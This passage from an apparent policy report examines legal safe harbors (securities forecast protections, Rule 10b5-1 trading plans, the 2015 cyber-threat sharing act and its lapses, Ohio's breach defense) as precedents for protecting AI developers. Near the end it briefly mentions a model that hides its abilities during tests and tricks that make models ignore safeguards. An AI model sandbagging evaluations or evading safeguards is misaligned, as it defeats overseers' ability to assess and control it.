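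The judges also pointed out a conflict in Congress's instructions. A warning must cover the risks that could realistically upset the forecast, but courts are not supposed to examine the speaker's state of mind. It is hard to say which risks were realistic without asking which ones the company knew about. The judges suggested that Congress might want to clarify this.

Courts have therefore not accepted boilerplate, stock language that would suit almost any company. Companies still use it because it costs little, some trial judges have accepted long lists of general risks, and the actual-knowledge route may protect a company whose warning fails. This has led to many disputes. Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, counted 21 appeals court rulings and nearly 230 district court rulings on the provision in its first eleven years.

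SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has described companies' risk disclosures as "written by lawyers for lawyers". He blamed their length on defensive lawyering more than on SEC rules, according to the law firm Berman Tabacco's *SEC Chairman Highlights Shifting Priorities and Ongoing Changes at the SEC*. He suggested another safe harbor to protect companies that shortened their lists of risks. This might work if fear of lawsuits makes the lists long, but someone would again have to decide which risks a company could safely leave out.

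In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that more firms issued earnings and sales forecasts after the 1995 law passed, and that the average number of forecasts rose, as Congress had wanted. The law also made any securities fraud case harder to bring, by requiring plaintiffs to set out specific facts suggesting intent, so the safe harbor may not explain the whole increase.

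In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied companies' risk warnings. While detailed risk disclosure was largely voluntary, companies that faced a greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised their wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Companies at lower risk of lawsuits closed much of the gap after the SEC began to require risk factors in annual reports in 2005. The companies most likely to need the protection had therefore worked hardest to qualify for it, while those that seldom expected a lawsuit had little reason to do so until the SEC required it. An AI law that protected developers for publishing safety plans might likewise draw more careful plans from developers that expect lawsuits than from those that don't.

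### The exclusion of blank-check companies

Congress excluded some transactions from the 1995 protection because investors in them are especially exposed to optimistic forecasts. The exclusions listed in the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) include initial public offerings, tender offers and offerings by blank-check companies, which raise money before they have a business of their own.

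The best-known kind of blank-check company today is the special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. It sells shares to the public and then merges with a private company, which becomes publicly traded without an ordinary initial public offering. During the SPAC boom of 2020 and 2021, many of these private companies had little revenue and promoted their mergers with projections several years ahead. Such projections would have had no statutory protection in an ordinary initial public offering. SPACs claimed that protection because the SEC's old definition of a blank-check company covered only issuers of penny stock, and most SPACs raised too much money to meet it.

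In January 2024 the SEC adopted a definition of "blank check company" without the penny-stock test, which barred SPACs from using the safe harbor from July 1 of that year. Congress did not change the statute, and other companies kept their protection.

Companies that merge with SPACs may still have some protection for their forecasts. Courts had developed a similar doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which adequate warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Venable notes that every federal circuit recognizes it in some form. No study seems to have compared merger projections before and after July 2024. Such a comparison would be difficult because the boom had ended well before the rule took effect, and the companies that still merged with SPACs may have differed from the earlier ones.

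### Selling shares under a plan

Executives receive much of their pay in shares and have ordinary reasons to sell some of them, such as buying a house or diversifying. But they often have material nonpublic information (unpublished facts that would matter to an investor), and trading on it is illegal. Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, gives them an affirmative defense if they set up a written trading plan while unaware of any such information. A broker then carries out the plan, and the sales remain protected even if the executive later learns material information.

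A plan might instruct a broker to sell 1,000 shares on the first Monday of every month. But the original rule also let an executive set up a plan for a single sale and make it the same day. No one had to tell the public that the plan existed, and the executive could cancel it at any time, even after learning inside information.

Insiders could profit from the freedom to cancel planned trades. Suppose a drug company executive plans a sale for the week before clinical trial results come out. If she learns the trial failed, she lets the sale go ahead before the share price falls. If she learns it succeeded, she cancels and sells later for more. She uses inside information either way, but cancelling is not a trade. According to Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny*, the SEC reasoned that there could be no securities fraud without a transaction. Mercatus Center's *Some Challenges for Congress’s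 Proposed Reform of Insider Trading Plans* concludes that the agency seems to have known from the start that insiders might cancel strategically or hide illegal trades inside invalid plans.

Researchers test for this with abnormal returns, which are the difference between a share's return and that of the market, or of similar companies, over the same period. If a share does 5% worse than the market after an executive sells it, the abnormal return is −5% and the executive has avoided a relative loss. One such sale may be luck, but a consistent pattern over thousands of sales suggests that sellers had information that wasn't public.

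The Rule 10b5-1 defense was supposed to be for people who traded without an information advantage. But Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that plan sales tended to come after good company performance and before bad performance. According to Mondaq's summary, a December 2006 draft of the study covered more than 100,000 plan trades by over 3,000 executives at almost 1,250 companies. These trades beat the market by more than 6% over six months, while trades by colleagues without plans beat it by 1.9%.

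Other researchers disagreed. Sen studied sales between January 2003 and June 2006 and found that abnormal returns after plan sales were statistically indistinguishable from zero. He argued that the usual method of averaging gives too much weight to sales followed by falling prices. *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) found that chief executives' plan sales were in general less opportunistic than their sales outside plans, but that opportunism rose when a sale made up a larger share of the executive's wealth in the company. Chief executives also appeared to benefit from canceling plans selectively, setting minimum sale prices, and managing their companies' reported earnings. A waiting period does not prevent earnings management, because a chief executive can plan a sale months ahead and arrange for good figures to come out just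 before it.

### Three warning signs

Part of the disagreement came from poor data. Most insiders did not have to disclose when they adopted a plan. Those who sold restricted stock had to report the date on a form, but nearly all filed it on paper, and the SEC destroyed the paper forms after 90 days. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used data bought from a company that had scanned the forms before they were destroyed. The data covered 20,595 plans adopted by 10,123 executives at 2,140 firms, with sales worth $105.3 billion between January 2016 and May 2020.

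With the adoption dates, they could measure how long each executive had waited before the first sale. The median was 76 days, but 1% of plans started trading on the day of adoption. They identified three warning signs:

| Warning sign | Share of plans | Return relative to the industry in the six months after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Short wait before the first sale | 14% within 30 days, 39% within 60 days | −2.5% for waits under 30 days; −1.5% for waits of 30 to 60 days |
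| Only one sale in the plan | 49% | About −4% with a short wait; also negative with longer waits |
| First sale before the results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan | 38% | −2% to −3% |

Plans without these features showed no systematic avoidance of losses. The quickest sales were also larger. Their median was $573,000, compared with $360,000 for sales under plans with a wait of more than six months. Larcker and colleagues cautioned that they could not say whether any particular executive had broken the law. But executives usually know how a quarter went before the company announces it, so it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a plan adopted and used in that period.

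This is gaming in the sense used earlier. The executives had a written plan, a broker and a date of adoption, all of which fitted the letter of the rule. But outsiders could hardly ever check the most important condition, that the executive had no inside information when adopting the plan. Courts generally did not treat plan sales as suspicious, even when they came soon after adoption, although a few judges rejected the defense where sales were unusually large or fast.

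### The amendments of December 2022

The SEC adopted its amendments on December 14, 2022. For directors and officers, the main changes were these:

- **Waiting period.** They must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and sometimes up to 120.
- **Certification.** They must state that they are acting in good faith and have no material nonpublic information.
- **Overlapping plans.** They may not run several plans at once, apart from limited exceptions. A second plan may begin only after the first has finished and its own waiting period has passed.
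- **Single-sale plans.** They may adopt only one in any 12 months.
- **Good faith.** They must act in good faith for the life of the plan, where the old rule looked only at its adoption.
- **Disclosure.** Companies must report when insiders adopt, change or end plans, and insiders must mark plan sales on their trading forms.

NASPP, an association for managers of employee stock plans, notes an exception for shares sold to pay taxes on stock awards and a shorter, 30-day wait for other employees. Romero's *Change of Plans* distinguishes the new conditions for using the defense from companies' disclosure duties. As with any safe harbor, an executive who sells too early loses the defense but has not necessarily broken the law.

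The amendments only partly address the three warning signs. The SEC first proposed a 120-day wait, and Larcker and colleagues had recommended four to six months. In their data, plans as a whole stopped avoiding losses once the wait exceeded 60 days, so the 90-day wait looks long enough. Single-sale plans, however, avoided losses regardless of the wait. The researchers wanted the SEC to end the defense for these plans, but it allowed one a year.

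An officer who adopts a trading plan cannot make the first sale until the later of 90 days after adoption or two business days after the company files its report for the quarter in which the officer adopted the plan, but the wait cannot exceed 120 days. The law firm A&O Shearman's *SEC changes requirements for rule 10b51 plans* therefore describes the wait as 90 to 120 days.

Take an officer who adopts a plan on March 1, 2023, two days after the waiting period took effect. Under the old rule, she could have started selling that week. Now 90 days takes her to May 30 and 120 days to June 29. Where she falls between them depends on her company's calendar, as these invented filing dates show:

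| Quarter ends | Company files its report | Two business days later | Earliest first sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | May 4 | May 8 | May 30, because 90 days is later |
| April 30 | June 7 | June 9 | June 9, because the filing is later |
| May 31 | July 6 | July 10 | June 29, because of the 120-day cap |

Suppose the officer in the first row knew on March 1 that the company was about to lose its largest customer. If she sold 10,000 shares at $50 on March 6, and the price fell to $40 when the company reported its results on May 4, she avoided a loss of $100,000. The old rule already denied her the defense, but an investor who sued would have had to find out about the plan and then show what she knew. Under the new rule she cannot sell until May 30. By then investors will know about the customer and her information will be worth nothing, so nobody has to prove what she knew in March.

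In the third row, the cap lets her sell before the company reports on the quarter. This weakens the rule less than it seems to, because she adopted the plan on the first day of that quarter and probably knew little about how it would go.

### What insiders did afterwards

The largest effect was on the timing of sales. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) examined 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Some of the remaining early sales were made under plans adopted before the amendment, which kept the old terms. Several hundred sales under newer plans broke the waiting period and so had no defense, but on average the share price did not fall after them.

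Sales that would once have come early moved mostly to between 90 and 120 days after adoption. This fits well with Morse's prediction that lobbyists would spend exactly the $10 that a safe harbor allowed. The bunching does less damage here because the SEC chose a point by which most of the insider's advantage should have expired.

Researchers disagree about whether insiders also made less money. Kim and colleagues found that abnormal returns rose by 1.9 percentage points for the 30 days after a plan sale and by 6.3 points for the 180 days after, so the sellers were avoiding smaller losses. Plan sales also became 3.4 percentage points less common before disappointing earnings. Returns after sales outside plans rose too, but by less. Comparing the two kinds of sales helps separate the effect of the rule from that of a rising stock market.

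Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, studied 158,000 sales by executives and found, in contrast, that executives' abnormal returns did not decline after the reform. They too found large abnormal returns on quick sales and single-sale plans before the reform, and they agree that it closed those loopholes. To explain the lack of a decline, they suggest that some executives had already restrained themselves before the rule changed, and that others later moved their opportunistic trades closer to the new rule's limits.

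The finding on timing is much firmer than either finding on profits because it rests on counting days, while abnormal returns depend on the benchmark and the period. The years before the amendments included a falling market in 2022, and the years after were mostly good for the market. When Kim and colleagues left out the 2022 downturn, their main result on returns held, but the fall in plan sales ahead of poor earnings was no longer statistically significant on its own. When they extended the earlier period back to 2006, the results were weaker.

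At almost the same time, on March 1, 2023, the government announced criminal charges against Terren Peizer, chief executive of the health company Ontrak. He had begun selling shares three days after adopting a trading plan, while Ontrak was losing a major customer. It was the first criminal prosecution for insider trading based on the use of such a plan, and a jury convicted him in June 2024. Executives may have become more careful because of his prosecution as well as the rule.

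Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) add in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* that companies' own policies may explain some of the improvement. More than 90% of public companies have insider trading policies, which often go further than the law. From 2020 onward, officials and law firms urged companies to tighten them, and a month before the SEC required waiting periods, one firm advised companies to adopt them. Kim and colleagues found the biggest improvements at companies with weak policies, but Honigsberg and Jackson think this could equally reflect those companies catching up with the policies of others. Kim and colleagues' results cannot show which explanation is right, because they identified weak policies by the share of insiders who sold soon after adopting a plan, which is also the behavior that the SEC restricted.

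Critics had warned that tougher conditions would drive insiders away from plans, and the share of insiders' sales made under plans did fall slightly, from 52.5% to 50.3%. The true decline was probably somewhat larger, because insiders under-reported plan sales before the SEC added a checkbox to the form. The share had peaked at 61% in late 2021 and was already falling before the amendments.

Insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did. They made about as many sales outside plans as before, so they seem to have given up the quick plan sales without replacing them. They continued to make opportunistic sales outside plans, where the waiting period does not apply. Counting plans is harder because companies did not have to report them before 2023. The SEC now estimates that about 8,700 people a year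 make the new certification, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Insider Trading Plan Confirmation Process* (2026), but it has no earlier figure for comparison.

The cancellation of trading plans remains the clearest weakness. Companies must now disclose cancellations, but only in their next quarterly or annual report, which came an average of 82 days after the cancellation. Kim and colleagues found 311 apparently discretionary cancellations up to June 2025, and share prices tended to rise afterwards, as they would if insiders were canceling ahead of good news. Insiders' duty to act in good faith for the life of a plan might cover some of these cases, but a plaintiff would again have to prove what the insider knew.

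Faster disclosure seems to work where the SEC required it. Insiders who give shares to charity can claim a larger tax deduction if the price is high on the day of the gift, and some appear to have backdated gifts to a day when the price peaked. The SEC's amendments cut the time allowed for reporting gifts to two business days, and the average delay fell from about 55 days to five. For gifts above $1 million, prices no longer showed the suspicious pattern of falling just after the gift.

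The amendments may have had a drawback for other investors. At the companies most affected, share prices became slightly less efficient by one statistical measure, perhaps because informed insiders were selling less and so revealing less information. Kim and colleagues call this drawback modest.

### Conditions made of words and conditions made of dates

Anyone can check whether an officer waited 90 days by comparing the plan's adoption date with the date of the first sale. Deciding whether Baxter's warning was meaningful required a judge to know which risks mattered most to the company in November 2001. The fixed period also let researchers report the share of sales made before it ended, but nobody can produce a similar figure for warnings that are not meaningful.

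The waiting period also works because it makes cheating less profitable. Inside information usually loses its value once the company publishes its results, so an officer who complies has much less to gain from lying about what she knew. A company that lengthens its list of risks gives up almost nothing and can still publish the same misleading forecast. Certification under the amended rule is more like these risk warnings, because a dishonest officer can still sign it, although a false certification may help prosecutors later.

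After the amendments, 1 in 5 plan sales still lacked an adoption date, which makes them hard to check. The SEC required the date but left no space for it on the insider's trading form, which may explain the omissions.

Both kinds of condition can become outdated. Baxter and American Express left their warnings unchanged while their risks changed, and a court could notice this and hold it against them. A waiting period, like any other fixed rule, lacks that safeguard.

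The SEC appears to have left the conditions of Rule 10b5-1 unchanged in 2025 and 2026. In early 2026 it asked to continue the certification without changes. But on May 5, 2026, it proposed letting companies report results twice a year instead of quarterly. The SEC warned in the proposal that this could increase worries about insider trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026).

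For example, if the officer who adopts a plan on March 1 worked at a company that reported its first-half results in August, the 120-day cap would still let her start selling on June 29. She might then sell before the company published bad news that she already knew in March. The SEC could prevent this by raising the cap for companies that report twice a year.

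## The 2015 law protecting cyber-threat sharing, and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) is a federal safe harbor for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It expired on September 30, 2025, because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it six weeks later, let it lapse again for a few days in early 2026, and has since kept it in force with short extensions. The act is a close precedent for protecting AI developers that share evaluations, because it lets rivals exchange technical warnings with each other and with the government. Its lapses also offer a rare chance to see what companies do when protection stops. The act has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the government's main system for sharing threat data.

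### What a company can share, and what it gains

The act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" describes an attack or a way of carrying one out, such as the address of a malicious website or a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is a device or technique that detects, prevents or limits an attack, such as a filter that blocks the website. Nobody has to share either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), companies that follow the act's rules gain protection against several risks:

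| Risk to the company | What the act does |
|---|---|
| A private lawsuit over the sharing | Removes liability for sharing and for some related activities, such as monitoring computer systems |
| An antitrust claim | Exempts the sharing that the act authorizes |
| A public-records request | Exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Use by a regulator | Limits how regulators can use the information |
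| Loss of legal privilege | Lets a company share without giving up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice |

The 2015 sharing act offers much stronger protection than the antitrust safety zones, which bound only the agencies that announced them. The act binds private plaintiffs as well and overrides conflicting state law, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

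Suppose a hospital finds that an email to its billing office carried malicious software. The sender's address and the website that the software contacts are indicators, and the hospital may share them for a cybersecurity purpose. But the email also contains a patient's name and diagnosis, which have no direct connection to the attack. To qualify, the hospital must remove them before sharing and protect the threat information it holds against unauthorized access.

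If the hospital sends the indicators to the government, it needs to use an approved channel to be sure of protection from lawsuits. CISA (2024) notes in its guidance for companies that the act's authorization to share can apply even where its liability protection does not. A hospital that emailed an official at another agency might therefore have acted lawfully but have no protection if sued.

The act doesn't shield the hospital from liability for the break-in itself, so patients can still sue it for careless security. This makes the act close to the narrower kind of shield, which protects reporting but preserves the incentive to prevent harm. Some companies find it too narrow. Errol Weiss is chief security officer of Health-ISAC, an organization through which health companies share threat information. He told Infosecurity Magazine that companies' lawyers worry that sharing incident details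 more widely could lead to class actions. Weiss wants the act to protect incident information explicitly. But the details most useful to other hospitals, such as the weakness the attacker exploited, may also be the best evidence of negligence.

Companies show little sign of having gamed these conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. A company also has little to gain from sharing a useless indicator, whereas an executive could make money from a badly timed trading plan. The more serious problem has been that many companies shared nothing through the system the government built for them.

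### A protected system that lost most of its users

In 2016, the government launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free to join. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment. When one participant submits an indicator, AIS removes the submitter's identity and passes the indicator to the others within moments, without anyone having to write a report.

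DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
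| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

The total fell 93% between 2020 and 2022. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also reported a fall of nearly 96%, but that figure is for the collection open to federal agencies, which went from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. (The inspector general's 2025 report puts the fall in that collection at 99%, without giving the underlying numbers.)

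Most of the drop came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators and then stopped. According to FedScoop, it left over unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. The drop is therefore very weak evidence of whether companies value protection from lawsuits.

The number of participants outside the federal government is better evidence. It fell from 252 in 2020 to 71 in 2023, while the act was fully in force. The inspector general blamed CISA for not recruiting participants. CISA had paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organization had to find out about AIS on its own. But poor outreach can't explain the largest loss, from 252 participants to 129, which came between 2020 and 2021, before the pause.

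Officials described other difficulties that legal protection would not solve. Many commercial security products did not support the format that AIS uses. Participants also struggled to find the indicators relevant to their industry, and some preferred smaller data sets tailored to it. CISA now scores each indicator to help participants filter out false alarms. Some private participants told the inspector general's staff that they found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the staff contacted replied.

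The recovery in 2024 was as lopsided as the fall. A cybersecurity platform joined in March, began passing on its customers' indicators, and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The yearly totals also add the collections together, so they probably count many indicators twice.

Sharing also happens outside AIS, through industry groups, email and meetings, and nobody counts all of it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, concluded that the policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to sharing. That seems plausible, since companies had no readily available way to share with the government before the act. But GAO had no comparison with what would have happened without liability protection, and the Department of Homeland Security had begun work on AIS under earlier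 legal powers.

In 2022 Congress decided that voluntary sharing was not giving the government a full picture, and passed a separate law requiring certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule implementing that law. The rule was still under White House review in late November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

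### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress set the 2015 sharing act to expire after ten years. Every extension has been part of a government funding law, so the act's survival has depended on budget disputes unrelated to cybersecurity.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 | The act became law | September 30, 2025 |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | First lapse | |
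| November 12, 2025 | The law that ended a government shutdown revived the act | January 30, 2026 |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Second lapse | |
| February 3, 2026 | An annual funding law revived it again | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it before it could expire | December 11, 2026 |

Bureaucracy Times takes the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025) confirms the first revival, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the extension to December 11. On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Congress had not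 yet passed it.

During a lapse, companies could still share threat information, since no law prohibits it in general. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised its clients to reconsider how they shared. As before 2015, a company had to work out whether privacy, antitrust or public-records law applied to each exchange.

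The act still applies to actions it authorized and information obtained under it before the expiry date, under an exception in its sunset clause, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), written by seven inspectors general. A company that shared an indicator in August 2025 therefore kept its protection in October. Congress had provided in advance for companies that relied on the act, which a repeal or a court ruling need not do.

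It is less clear whether the act protects information that companies shared during the gap. In October 2025 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill to renew the act for ten years and protect companies retroactively for the period of the lapse. Congress has not passed the bill, but Wiley Rein describes the February 2026 law as a retroactive renewal from September 30, 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) explains that the law only replaced the statute's expiry date, and CISA's guidance treats both periods as lapses.

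If someone sued a company over information it shared in October 2025, the company could argue that the statute now reads as though it had never expired. The plaintiff could reply that Congress had a bill with explicit retroactive protection before it and passed a different one. Congress could have settled the question by adding a sentence to the February law.

### Why the Senate has not renewed it

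The act has wide support. The Trump administration wants a ten-year renewal without changes. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a version that would last through 2035. The House included a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill it passed in July 2026, but the Senate's version of the bill does not include one.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked any long-term renewal. He wants Congress to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to what the agency CISA did under the Biden administration, including its efforts to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Biden administration denied that this work restricted free speech.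 Peters has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Whether or not Paul is confused, he has a good reason to use the act for this purpose. A sunset gives lawmakers an occasion to review a law, but it also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal, and the more useful the law is, the more power they have. The two lapses came from that dispute and the funding fights around it. They don't show that Congress thought the safe harbor had failed, as the antitrust agencies thought theirs had. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Matishak expects it to go to Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

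### What happened to sharing during the lapses

Before the first lapse, supporters predicted serious damage. In CSIS's *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing* (2025), Peter Hyun and Michael Casey wrote that expiry would "unravel" the act's gains and that companies might stop sharing for fear of lawsuits. Hyun had been chief counsel to a senator in 2015, and Casey had been staff director of the Senate intelligence committee, which handled the original bill. The Congressional Research Service, which does not campaign for legislation, was more cautious. It thought companies might become less willing to share, but it also warned that the market for cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse" without the act's explicit authorizations.

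Sharing does not seem to have fallen dramatically during the first lapse. About a month in, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen was asking for a ten-year renewal at the time, and reporting a decline would have helped his case, which makes his statement more believable. But he also credited the steadiness to his own agency's reputation, which gave him a reason to report it. He expected trouble later, once the shutdown ended and the government began longer conversations with technology suppliers.

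Weiss gave a more detailed account in November 2025, after the act's first revival, in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* (2025). He said that sharing among Health-ISAC's members had been growing for years and that the lapse had almost no effect on it. "The real hit," he said, was to organizations' willingness to share with the federal government. He also thought his group was receiving less from federal agencies, and named both the lapse and staff cuts as causes.

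Weiss wanted a permanent or ten-year renewal, which gave him a reason to stress the damage, but his organization also benefits from appearing reliable whatever Congress does. The split he described still makes sense. Members of an industry group know each other and have agreed on how to treat what they receive. A company that gives information to the government has to think about regulators and public-records requests, the risks the act removed. Andersen's remark is hard to reconcile with this unless the health industry was unusual, or unless existing automated feeds kept running while companies became more careful about everything else.

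A year after the original expiry, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. Daniel wanted Congress to renew the act too, so his admission that little had changed carries some weight. His point about newcomers is weaker evidence, because companies that never joined are hard to observe.

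Business groups still make the stronger claim. In a letter of November 1, 2026, 35 of them told Congress that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". Their members receive the law's protection. According to Starks's report on the letter, the groups cited recent AI-assisted attacks as the reason for urgency, not evidence from the two lapses.

All these accounts are impressions, and the first lapse began and ended on the same days as a government shutdown, which kept many federal employees from working. The inspector general's published totals stop at 2024. CISA could provide better evidence by publishing monthly figures for private contributions to AIS before, during and after October 2025. Even monthly totals could mislead, because the departure of the one platform behind most of the 2024 figure would look like a general collapse in sharing.

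Better figures would still not show what companies would do if the protection ended permanently. Suppose that sharing saves a company $200,000 a year by helping it avoid attacks, but that without the act it would create expected legal costs of $300,000 a year. If the protection ended permanently, the company would lose $100,000 a year by sharing, so it would stop. Over a six-week lapse, sharing would save it about $23,000 and create about $35,000 in expected legal costs, for a net loss of about $12,000. The company would still keep sharing if shutting down its sharing system and restarting it would cost more than that. It would also keep sharing if it thought there was an even chance that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, because its expected legal costs would then halve to about $17,000, less than the $23,000 it would save.

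The second lapse was an even weaker test because it lasted only from a Saturday to the following Tuesday, which gave companies' lawyers little time to discuss it.

A company that has not yet joined must first pay for equipment, staff and legal advice, and it recovers that money only over years of sharing. If the protection is always due to expire within a few months, the company may wait, even if Congress always renews the act on time. This fits Daniel's impression that established members carried on while newcomers held back. It also suggests that short extensions can do harm that would not show up in counts of current sharing.

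### Definitions from before generative AI

The act's definitions are out of date in several places. The Congressional Research Service says they do not specifically address AI or explicitly cover devices that connect one network to another, such as home routers, which hackers have attacked. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that the act's age makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI.

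The inspectors general summarize the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. Stealing an AI model by breaking into a server clearly qualifies. A distillation attack, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers, is less certain to qualify, because the attacker may use an ordinary paid account and the system still works as it did before. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks.

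The act's definitions fit evaluation results even less well. If a developer learns that its own model hides its abilities during tests, there may be no attacker and no system under attack. A warning to other developers would then probably fall outside the act, even though it could be more valuable to them than a long list of malicious web addresses. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards comes closer, because the act covers methods of defeating security controls. Developers would have to decide case by case whether the act protects what they share, and a proposed antitrust exemption for AI developers that borrows these definitions would leave them with the same uncertainty.

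A sunset is supposed to give Congress a reason to fix such problems. The first two extensions changed only the act's expiry date, and the third appears to have done the same. Companies have mostly asked for a renewal without changes, because amendments would reopen the negotiation. But a ten-year renewal without changes would keep the 2015 definitions in force until the mid-2030s. Daniel has suggested renewing the current text for a medium term while Congress updates it for AI. This would give companies more certainty than another stopgap, but it would also set a new deadline, which another senator might use as Paul has used this one.

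## Data-breach defenses for firms that follow a security standard

The 2015 sharing act protects a company that warns others about an attack, but customers whose data the attackers took can still sue. In several states, a company that followed a recognized security standard before a breach can escape some of the liability for it. These laws reduce liability for the harm itself, which can weaken the incentive to prevent it. Their effect on security therefore depends largely on whether the standards actually prevent breaches.

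### How the Ohio defense works

Governor John Kasich signed the Ohio Data Protection Act on August 3, 2018, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's note to clients. Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* calls it the first American law to encourage security controls by offering a defense to breach lawsuits. The text, in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, covers businesses of any size, including nonprofits, banks and state universities. To use the defense, a business has to do the following:

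1. Write a security program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, encryption and locked server rooms.
2. Make the program "reasonably conform" to a listed framework. The general ones include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 standards. A hospital or bank can instead follow the federal security rules that already bind it. A business that uses the payment card industry's standard must combine it with a general framework.
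3. Scale the program to its size, its activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and its own resources.
4. Maintain the program and comply with it.
5. Raise the defense when someone sues over a breach, and prove that the program met these conditions.

The defense applies only to tort claims (lawsuits over civil wrongs such as negligence) that blame the breach on a lack of reasonable security. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that it does not cover claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute. Suppose hackers steal records from an Ohio manufacturer. The manufacturer can use the defense if a worker sues it in Ohio for negligence, but not if a customer sues for breach of a contract that promised encryption, or if a former worker sues in Illinois under Illinois law.

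Even against a negligence claim, the defense adds less than it appears to. The worker would already have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a company that reasonably conformed to a good framework would often win on that point. The defense gives the company a specific document to point to, but the company must then prove that it conformed. Hunton Andrews Kurth expected this to be hard, because many frameworks state their requirements only in general terms and tend to have no formal certification. NIST's framework, for example, lets each organization choose its own security targets. The "reasonably conforms" test therefore brings back much of the vagueness that a safe harbor is supposed to remove.

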